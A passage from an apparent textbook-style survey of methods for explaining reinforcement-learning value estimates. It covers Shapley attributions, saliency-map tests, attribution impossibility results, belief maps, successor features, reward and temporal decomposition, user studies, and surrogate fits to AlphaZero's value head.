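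The marginal answer relies on the estimate for a right arrow with 2 miles, a sign the car never encounters. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional treatment for this reason. They add that networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so the marginal treatment's main advantage, an exact zero for unused features, rarely matters in practice. Their argument is good for explaining what a feature reveals about the return, but less persuasive for explaining how a particular network computes its estimate.

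Tic-tac-toe shows how much explanations of outcomes and predictions can differ. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every state has a value of 0. In their example, the opponent is about to complete a line and the agent must block it. In the outcome explanation, the opponent's two marks get the largest shares, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose by failing to block. In the prediction explanation, all nine squares get exactly 0, because every state leads to a draw and no square helps to predict the result.

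The zeros are correct, but they don't mean the squares are unimportant. The shares are zero only if the estimates are exact, and a trained network with small errors would produce small shares that reflect only those errors. Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a software package that computes marginal Shapley values, to value functions. Beechey and colleagues point out that such results explain predictions and may mislead anyone who takes them as explanations of behaviour.

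A feature can also help the agent even as it lowers the value estimate. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code is AB and the agent has guessed AA. The clue shows that one letter is in the right place. This narrows the possible codes to two, so the clue gets a large positive share for both behaviour and outcome. Its share of the prediction is negative, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

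To see how important a feature is overall, one can average the absolute values of its shares over many states, which keeps positive and negative shares from cancelling. For SVERL's predictions, the signed average is always zero over the states the agent visits, because each share measures a departure from the average estimate. The robot's marginal battery shares of +2, 0 and −2 also average to zero.

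Shares can be misread even when they are computed correctly. Beechey and colleagues report that they accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's two coordinates in an earlier paper. They had still found an explanation for the swapped numbers, by focusing on only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

### The cost of an exact answer

Computing an exact SVERL explanation means averaging over the states for every subset of features. With n features, the amount of computation is proportional to 2ⁿ times the number of states. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a four-by-four Minesweeper board with 16 features and about 175,000 states, or roughly 11 billion combinations of subset and state. For an 84-by-84 image with one feature per pixel, the number of subsets has 2,125 digits.

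*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces both calculations with neural networks. One network receives a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the value estimate. It can't distinguish states that differ only in the hidden features, so it learns the average of their value estimates, which is v(C). Another network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features at once. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features so that the shares add up to the required total.

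They tested the method on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available. For outcomes, the hardest of the three to compute, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Errors in the network for v(C) carried over into the Shapley values. Replacing that network with single matching states chosen at random removed these errors and roughly halved the training time in a test on behaviour.

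Their larger tests covered behaviour in versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which had at least 280 billion states. Training settled after about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for v(C) and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the Shapley values, with no clear increase as the game grew. In smaller grid worlds, however, reaching a fixed target loss took more updates as the number of states increased. Nobody can compute the exact answers for the Mastermind games, so the results show that training is stable and computationally feasible but not that the shares are right, as Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge.

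In one experiment, they trained the explanation networks alongside the agent, while its value estimates were still changing, and tracked the error in the prediction shares. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error jumped when the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. An explanation network that learns too slowly can therefore describe an earlier version of the agent. They did not test whether the shares help people understand an agent.

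### Heat maps of game screens

For agents that see images, researchers usually display attributions as *saliency maps*, heat maps that highlight the pixels with the largest shares. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims that relied on saliency maps for evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

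Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall and hit the bricks at the top. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the screen, the tunnel was still there, but the maps did not consistently highlight it.

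In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's total reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. They also tested their impression that enemies were more salient when close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

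Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but can't confirm them. They assumed that an agent with a concept such as "tunnel" would respond to it similarly wherever it appears, so their tests check the human interpretation more than the maps. The Breakout map may have been accurate for a network that responds to missing bricks in one part of the screen, and only the general claim about tunnels wrong. The agents were also all trained with one method, A2C, which learns a policy and a value estimate together.

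In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to address this criticism by adding up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, tracking the totals during training and checking them against behaviour. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN, whose network outputs a value estimate for each action, and for agents trained with QR-DQN, which predicts the distribution of returns. The share was about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which both learn a policy and a value estimate together.

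Beylier and colleagues tested this by changing the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks affected none of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

The result is good evidence that these maps identified something the agents depended on. It is less specific evidence about value estimates, because the test measured game scores and the A2C and PPO maps came from a layer that the policy and the value estimate share. An object can affect the value estimate without affecting the choice of action, and the displayed score might be an example.

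### Testing the attribution methods

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

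Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With integrated gradients, randomizing the weights scrambled the signs of the shares, but the outline of the object often remained visible. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a bright object on a black background shows up regardless of what the network has learned.

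Later work questioned what these tests can establish. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images were designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps can easily get high scores. It also found that strongly active parts of a network tend to keep a large influence on the output after the layers above them become random, so even an accurate map should change only partly. The checks can reveal that a method ignores the weights, but they rank the remaining methods poorly.

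All of these experiments used image classifiers. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the randomization test to DQN agents in four Atari games. They compared five methods that hide or blur parts of the screen and record how the output changes. Most of the maps depended on the trained weights, but Noise Sensitivity responded only weakly to changes in the output layer because it combined the changes in all the actions' estimates. Measuring only the chosen action's estimate largely fixed this.

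Huber and colleagues also tested fidelity. They started with a completely hidden screen and revealed 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. They separately scored the estimate for the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and the action's advantage, which is how much that estimate exceeds the state's overall value.

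Occlusion was among the best methods for explaining the state-value output, while SARFA, which is designed to isolate what is specific to the chosen action, was best for the advantage output. In the examples Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, although the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of the state's value but doesn't favour one action over another. A map explaining why the agent moved left can therefore omit something that strongly affects its value estimate.

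The results also depended on how the experimenters hid the pixels, and no method did well on every measure. For the value of states in Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion with black squares scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.53 for a random map. When the hidden pixels had random colours, it scored 0.54 and the random map scored 0.85. Occlusion with grey squares did well when the hidden pixels had random colours, but about as badly as a random map when they were black.

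The full screen's estimate is 1 on this scale, so an average of 3.08 means that some partly hidden screens had much higher estimates than the full screen. A map scores better if it finds pixels that raise the estimate, even above its original value. The choice of baseline in the key-and-door example raises the same difficulty, but here the network was never trained to estimate the value of partly hidden screens.

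### Predicting the effect of a change

People often want to use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at this.

A feature's attribution doesn't determine whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the value estimate. Suppose the only feature is x = 1, with a baseline of 0. One value function is 10x. Another rises as 15x until it reaches 12 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −10, so it also equals 10 at x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 10 − 0 = 10 for both functions, but a small increase in x raises the first estimate and lowers the second.

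The theorem extends this to many features. It covers any method that is complete and that, when a function is a sum of separate one-feature functions, gives each feature the share it would get alone. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet both conditions. For any two ways a function might behave near an input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that behaves each way and gives the feature the same attribution. A person who sees only the attribution can't tell them apart:

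probability of detecting the behaviour + probability of correctly ruling it out ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 1. Both probabilities refer to the worst case over the models in the class.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. The class of models must also allow functions to change slope freely outside that range, as ReLU networks can. Linear functions have a constant slope, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and their attributions reveal the effect of a change. Plain gradients are also reliable for small enough changes, because they don't depend on a distant baseline.

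The theorem doesn't cover SVERL's conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because they can give credit to a feature that an additive function doesn't use. This doesn't make them better at predicting the effect of a change. In the road-sign example, they were the same for a function that uses only the arrow and one that uses only the distance.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether these worst-case failures also occur in trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The experiments did not include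 value networks, and a value network trained on a few physical measurements might behave more like the tabular examples.

When features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows with a computer-checked proof. For example, two robots with duplicate parcel counters can learn swapped weights for the counters and still give identical estimates. A ranking that follows the weights then differs between the robots. A ranking that stays the same must either contradict at least one robot's weights or leave the counters unranked.

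Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what you want to know, then changing the inputs and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations can check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. For the key-and-door networks, four evaluations are enough to show that the agent needs both features. The Shapley values of 5 and 5 could not show this. The changed inputs have to be states that can occur, because the two networks can disagree about other states.

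## Recovering the future rewards behind an estimate

The delivery robot's estimate of 10 after its first delivery could represent many schedules of rewards. An attribution doesn't show which one, because it divides the estimate among features of the present state. The outcome explanations of Beechey and colleagues explain the return itself, but they also divide a single total among features and don't show when the rewards arrive.

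The timing of rewards can matter a great deal to someone who relies on the agent. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up or down. If it flies up, it gets nothing for four steps and then a treasure chest worth 4. If it flies down, it gets nothing on the first step and then a coin worth 1 on each of the next four. Both routes give a total reward of 4, but with a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down has a value of 3.52, because the coins come sooner. If the drone's battery might fail after three steps, the timing would matter much more, since by then the drone would have two coins on one route and nothing on the other.

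### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that no analysis of the values can recover the future behind them when several policies are equally good. Their example has two decisions and no discounting. The agent first moves to an upper or a lower state for no reward. In either state, one action earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 1, and then the episode ends.

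The agent can collect at most 2, by either route. The start therefore has a value of 2, and both first moves have *Q-values* (value estimates for a state and an action together) of 2. An agent that always goes up and one that always goes down can have the same values everywhere, so nobody can tell from those values which route an estimate of 2 refers to.

Yau and colleagues state their theorem for every decision process with more than one optimal policy. A single example can't prove that, but it shows that no method can read futures from values in every case. The example depends on the tie. If the lower route yielded at most 1.9, someone with all the Q-values and a map of the states could find the upper route by following the highest value at each step. Without a map, the future is unclear even when only one policy is optimal, as the robot's estimate of 10 shows.

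The theorem also allows explanations that use more than the values. An analyst with a simulator can place the agent at the start, run it and see which way it goes. This works because the agent has some rule for breaking ties, even though the rule doesn't appear in the values.

However, a simulation shows what the agent will do, which may differ from the future its estimate was based on. For example, simulating the robot after its first delivery produces rewards worth 9, so those rewards can't be the ones its estimate of 10 was based on.

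### The same limit for linear weights

Readable weights aren't enough to recover the future rewards behind an estimate. In the A-B-C example, TD(0) settled on a weight of 5 for the constant and −1 for the feature f. The state with f gave a reward of −1 and then led to a reward of 10. In a different process, every episode ends after one step, with a reward of 4 in the state with f and 5 in the other states. TD(0) settles on 5 and −1 here too, although no further reward follows the state with f.

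The theorem of Parr and colleagues, which links the weights w to a linear model of the world, shows how general the ambiguity is. Someone who has only w can choose almost any coefficients P for predicting the next features and still find reward coefficients r that fit:

r = w − γPw

The only restriction on the model is that its predictions must not grow faster than discounting shrinks them. With n features there are n weights, but the model has n + n² coefficients, so the weights can't determine the model.

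An analyst who also had the training data could fit r and P and run the model forwards. For the fully trained robot at the start of its shift, the model predicts rewards of 10, 3.33, 3.33, 1.11, 1.11 and so on. Their discounted sum is 17.81, the same as the TD estimate, but the actual rewards are 10, 0 and 10. The predicted rewards include fractions of a delivery and continue after the shift has ended.

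### Recording where the agent expects to go

Yau and colleagues conclude that the learner has to record more during training. Their main example uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning in which the target is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. For every Q-value, they also store a *belief map*, H(s, a). It lists the expected number of future visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Each update to a Q-value comes with a matching update to its map:

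Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The maps don't affect the Q-values, so the agent learns what it would have learned without them.

Suppose the robot uses a table instead of features, starts with zeros everywhere and has a step size of 0.5. After two shifts, its estimate for the state after the first delivery is 2.25, although the true value is 9. The belief map for that state contains 0.75 visits to the state itself, which pays nothing, and 0.225 visits to the second address, which pays 10, so the estimate is 0.225 × 10 = 2.25. It is too low because the correct number of discounted visits to the second address is 0.9, and training has so far passed back only a quarter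 of that.

In general, we can multiply each expected visit by its reward, add up the results and get the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds at every moment of training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. At the start both sides are zero. If the rule holds before an update, and R is the list of rewards, then

new H · R = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a*)] = new Q

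so it holds afterwards as well. If the maps start with random numbers, the rule can fail at first, but the maps still approach the true visit counts.

Yau and colleagues used belief maps to compare a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored experiences. The poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it expected to go bust more often than the well-trained agent did. The belief maps showed this difference, but the Q-values could not. Simulating the poorly trained agent's play with a fair deck would show that it stops early, but not that it overestimates the risk of going bust.

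In Taxi, the maps for the two best actions in one state showed different routes that were equally good, so the tie in the theorem also occurs in a standard test problem. A map doesn't show the order of events, so the taxi's outward and return journeys overlap. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit in two steps' time or an 81% chance of being there now.

The maps also take up a lot of space. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a table of Q-values has 3,000 entries, while a full set of belief maps has 9 million. For larger problems, a second neural network can learn the maps, but the proof no longer applies because the networks start from random weights. To balance a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues divided the possible states into 162 bins. Their value network had two outputs, one for each action, and their belief network had 648. They acknowledge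 that the method is best suited to problems small enough for tables, and suggest recording concepts that people recognize, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states.

### Separating the rewards from the route

Recording features instead of states makes the maps smaller. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward on each step is a weighted sum of features φ of that step:

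reward = φ · w

The *successor features* ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of those features under the agent's policy, so the Q-value is ψ(s, a) · w. TD learning can estimate ψ by using the features in place of rewards. If there is one feature for every state, ψ is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which closely resembles a belief map.

For the robot, one feature could count the parcels delivered on each step and another the battery bars used. At the start of the shift, the discounted totals are 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 parcels and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 bars. With a reward of 10 per parcel and nothing for the battery, the value is 18.1. If the owner then subtracts 1 from the reward for each bar used, the value of the same route can be recalculated as 18.1 − 2.71 = 15.39 without the robot driving it again.

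Barreto and colleagues designed successor features for this kind of change, where only the rewards differ. The new values are still for the old policy, and another policy might now be better. If the agent has stored successor features for several policies, it can compare their action values under the new rewards and take the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as each of the old ones, provided the values are exact.

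Ordinary linear weights lack this separation, because TD learning has already combined the predicted features with their rewards.

How much successor features explain depends on the features. Barreto and colleagues point out that a feature equal to the reward itself can represent any reward function. Its successor feature would just be the Q-value, so it would add no explanation. Features learned by a network may also have no names. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a method that trains features to predict the reward and to retain enough information to reconstruct the state. Neither aim gives a feature a meaning that people can recognize, so a prediction that feature 37 will add up to 4.2 would not explain much.

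### Splitting the estimate by type of reward

Designers often build a reward from named parts, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, and add them up before giving the agent the total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a 2019 paper by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, proposed keeping the parts separate. For each action, the agent learns one Q-value per type of reward, and it chooses the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

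The parts must all describe the same future. Suppose a robot is approaching a junction where it can turn left for a parcel worth 10 or right for a charging bonus of 8, but can't do both. An earlier method called HRA updates each part as if the agent will do whatever is best for that type of reward. The delivery part is then 10 and the charging part is 8, for a total of 18 that no route can provide. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a method called drQ, which first finds the action that is best overall and updates every part for that action, so the parts are 10 and 0.

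They saw this failure in a small grid world, where an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to take it. Its separate estimates showed that HRA predicted extra gold for every action that didn't end the episode, because the gold part was based on the agent fetching gold while the treasure part was based on it taking the treasure. The drQ agent had no such conflict and learned the best route.

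Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when the values are stored in a table, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. If two actions have the same total value but earn different types of reward, the correct split depends on how the agent breaks the tie. This is the same problem as in Yau and colleagues' example.

To explain a choice between two actions, we can subtract the parts for one from the parts for the other. With many types of reward, this may give a long list. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose the chosen action has advantages of 4, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 5 and 1. The disadvantages total 6, so the advantages of 4 and 3 are enough. The disadvantage of 5 shows why both are necessary, since 4 alone would not outweigh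 it. The explanation can leave out the advantage of 1 and the disadvantage of 1.

The method revealed problems in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a rocket. The game's designers had added *shaping rewards*, small bonuses and penalties for things like speed and distance from the landing pad, to guide the agent while it learns. The separate estimates showed that these rewards governed almost all of the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. For an HRA agent, some estimates for penalties were large and positive, though a penalty is never above zero and its estimate should not be either. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive errors early in training, which bootstrapping then amplified. A single total would probably have hidden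 the error, since a total can be positive for legitimate reasons.

### Splitting the estimate by time

*Temporal Reward Decomposition*, a method from Towers and colleagues, splits the estimate according to when the rewards arrive. The network has N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N predict the discounted reward on each of the next N steps, and the last predicts the sum of everything later. With N = 4, the drone's outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down. Each action's outputs add up to its ordinary Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

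To train the outputs, the learner shifts the next state's predictions back by one step:

first output → the reward just received

each middle output → γ × the previous output for the next state

last output → γ × the sum of the last two outputs for the next state

The table shows the correct outputs for the robot with N = 2.

| Moment in the shift | Next reward | Reward after that | Everything later | Sum |
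|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| After the first delivery | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| At the second address | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At the start, for example, the last output is 0.9 × (9 + 0) = 8.1. Each output needs its own target. Towers and colleagues also trained only the sum, with the ordinary Q-learning loss, and the outputs did not converge to the correct rewards. Outputs of 5, 5 and 8.1 have the same sum as 10, 0 and 8.1, so the error in the sum is the same for both.

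A long task would need many outputs if each covered one step, but one output can cover several steps. Six outputs that each cover five steps reach as far ahead as 30 single-step outputs, but give less detail about timing.

Towers and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, starting from DQN agents that already played well. They trained a new network with the extra outputs, first on a million steps of the old agent's stored experience and then on four million steps of its own play. With N = 25, one run per game gave these scores:

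| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The extra outputs slowed training by about 10%, from 274 steps per second for an ordinary DQN agent to 248. However, the retrained network is a new agent. Its Q-values came close to the original's, but many different schedules of rewards would fit the original's Q-values, so the predicted schedule describes the new agent and may not match what the original had learned.

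In Space Invaders, the retrained agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, and in Breakout about every 15. The predictions for nearby rewards were sharp, while those further away spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. In these examples each reward was either 0 or 1, so the expected reward at each step was also the probability of getting one. But these separate probabilities don't show how rewards on different steps are related. A prediction of 0.5 on each of two neighbouring steps could mean that exactly one reward will come, on one step or the other, or that there is an equal chance of two rewards or none.

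Comparing the predictions for two actions can show whether a choice has lasting consequences. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing at once brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting did, and after that the predictions were nearly the same. The separate outputs also allow a saliency map for each future reward. In Breakout, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, and the map for the reward 40 steps later emphasized the bricks more. This difference seems sensible, but the usual doubts about saliency maps apply, and Towers and colleagues did not test it by changing the game.

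### Explaining an agent after training

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) classifies reward decomposition as an intrinsic method because it is part of the agent's own decision model. One can also leave a trained agent unchanged and learn about its future separately. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues do this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) for any fixed policy, including one that an outsider can run but not inspect.

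Their method learns the expected total reward over the next step, the next two steps and so on up to a horizon H. The target for each total is the reward just received plus the discounted total from the next state over one fewer step. Subtracting each total from the next gives the discounted reward that each added step contributes. From the start of the robot's shift, the totals are 10, 10 and 18.1, so the steps contribute 10, 0 and 8.1. Dividing 8.1 by the third step's discount of 0.81 gives the actual reward of 10.

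The same procedure works for events, such as running out of fuel, and gives the probability of the event on each step. The training data can come from a different policy that explores more widely, so the method can predict what would happen after an action that the agent would never choose. This prediction is needed to explain why the agent rejected the action.

The explanation omits rewards beyond the horizon. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the missing part of the value is at most γᴴ / (1 − γ). Keeping this below 0.05 requires a horizon of at least 51 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 757 steps for 0.99.

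Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic, in which each move has a 10% chance of failing but still uses fuel. When the taxi started with 10 units of fuel, the method predicted that it would probably pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, the method predicted that the taxi would refuel first and pick up the passenger around step 18 or later. A Q-value for each state would not have shown this change of plan.

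They compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones, found mean squared errors below 0.001 for every event, and took this as evidence that the explanations were trustworthy. But the largest errors were 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the policy chose and up to 0.78 for the ones it rejected. Most explanations were therefore accurate, but an answer to "why not the other action?" could occasionally be badly wrong. The tests used only tables, so they didn't measure how large the errors would be with neural networks.

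*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator instead of extra training. It lets people ask about an agent in ordinary language. One language model chooses a suitable explanation method, and others write any code needed and describe the results. For a question about expected outcomes, the system runs the trained policy forwards in the simulator and records the rewards at each step. A language model also rewrites the reward function's code to report each type of reward separately. This breaks the rewards down by time and type without changing the agent.

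Kim and colleagues tested it on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. The breakdown showed that the agent first reduced the error in one tank and then reduced both errors together. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the right explanation method for 97.5% of 90 test questions. That figure measures only the choice of method. They judged the explanations by looking at examples.

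A simulated run can mislead if the simulator is inaccurate or the run is not typical. Ruggeri and colleagues raise the second problem about an earlier method that shows only the most likely future. In their version of Taxi, the most likely ten-move drive has no traffic, but the chance of that is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Averaging many runs would solve this problem but take more computation.

The methods differ in what someone has to supply and in how they were combined with the agent in the published tests.

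| Method | What it requires | What it adds | Relation to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief maps | A manageable list of states | An expected visit count for every pair of state and action | Learned alongside the Q-values |
| Successor features | Features that determine the reward | One estimate per feature | Part of the agent |
| Reward types | A reward with separate, named parts | One estimate per type | Part of the agent |
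| Temporal Reward Decomposition | A number of steps to predict | N + 1 outputs per action | A retrained copy |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | A list of outcomes, a horizon and more experience | One estimate per outcome and step | Learned afterwards for a fixed policy |
| Simulator rollouts | A simulator, and the reward program for a split by type | New simulations for each question | No training |

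The divisions in the first four rows are also expected sums under some policy, so in principle we could learn any of them by watching a trained agent act. But they would then describe the future that the agent's behaviour leads to, like the last two rows. If the blackjack agent overestimated its chance of going bust, a belief map learned from fresh experience with a fair deck would be correct, so it would not show the mistake. The record has to come from the same updates as the estimate to show what future the estimate was built on, but fresh experience is better for checking whether the estimate is right.

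### Whether people can use the answer

A person who knows the expected rewards may still not understand the agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

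| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The summary of expected rewards came from Temporal Reward Decomposition. People who saw it beat guessing mainly by identifying the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they did 50.5% of the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance, and those who were more confident in their answers were not more accurate.

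The reward rules differed in ways that a schedule could show. The survival agent received 0.5 on every step, while the dot-eating agent received 1 for each dot. To use this difference, people had to work out the pattern of rewards each goal would produce and compare it with the summary. The video required less of this reasoning because it showed what the agent did next.

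## Fitting a simpler function to a value network

Another way to explain a value network is to approximate it with a simpler function that people can read, called a surrogate. An analyst chooses a set of states, records the network's estimate for each one, and fits the surrogate to those estimates. The analyst then measures fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the network, on states not used in the fit. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the network's estimates that the surrogate reproduces. A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the average estimate has an R² of 0.

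The choice of states affects both the surrogate and its fidelity. The two key-and-door networks both output 10 when the agent has the key at the door and 0 in the other three states. A surrogate depends only on these outputs, so it is the same for both networks.

| States used in the fit | Best linear surrogate | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equally often | −2.5 + 5x₁ + 5x₂ | 0.67 |
| Half with the key at the door, the rest split equally | −3 + 6x₁ + 6x₂ | 0.80 |
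| Only the two states at the door | 10x₁ | 1 |

The key's weight rises from 5 to 10 although the network hasn't changed. The last surrogate matches the network exactly on the states it was fitted to, but it would be off by 10 for an agent holding the key somewhere else.

High fidelity also doesn't make a surrogate accurate about the return. Suppose a network gives the delivery robot's three states the estimates from partway through learning, 18, 10 and 8. A linear surrogate reproduces them exactly, with a weight of 2 per battery bar and 6 per parcel. Fitting the same two features to the actual returns of 18.1, 9 and 10 gives weights of −1.0 and 10.7. The battery weight changes sign because the first fit describes the network's predictions and the second describes the returns on the route.

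### Piece values in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned to play chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network has one output that suggests moves and a value head that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted a surrogate to the value head using only the difference between the two sides in each type of piece:

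surrogate = tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + b)

The tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1. Beal and Smith's program learned an evaluation of the same form directly by TD, apart from the constant b and a change of scale. The ratios between piece weights therefore mean the same thing in both.

The fit used 100,000 positions from human games, excluding those in which both sides had the same pieces. It minimized the average absolute error, because squared error systematically underestimated the piece weights. McGrath and colleagues repeated the fit for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. The piece weights, divided by the pawn's weight, approached the values in chess books after about 128,000 steps. They plotted these results but didn't list the numbers.

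They tested the fits on 30,000 held-out positions but reported no goodness of fit. This is a serious gap, because even a poor fit can produce sensible piece values. The surrogate gives every position with level material the same estimate, tanh(b), so it can't explain any of the differences in the network's estimates for those positions. The weights show how the network's estimate tends to vary with material in human games, but not how much of the variation is explained by material.

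A second surrogate used six concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function. The concepts were material, imbalance (which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops), mobility, king safety, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues divided each concept by its standard deviation, so the sizes of the weights are comparable.

In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report confidence intervals across three training runs. Before training, no weight was detectably different from zero. The weights on material and space became detectable by 2,000 steps. Those on king safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after 8,000 steps and increased greatly from about 32,000. Imbalance received a tiny weight that soon fell back to about zero. The preprint had described space as emerging late with a low weight. The two accounts may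 be compatible, because a weight can be detectable long before it is large enough to matter.

Independent evidence supports the broad order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared games between saved versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had a crude understanding of material and the version at 32,000 had a solid one. The later version won all 100 of their games. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. These games also depended on AlphaZero's move suggestions and search, so they are only indirect evidence about the value head.

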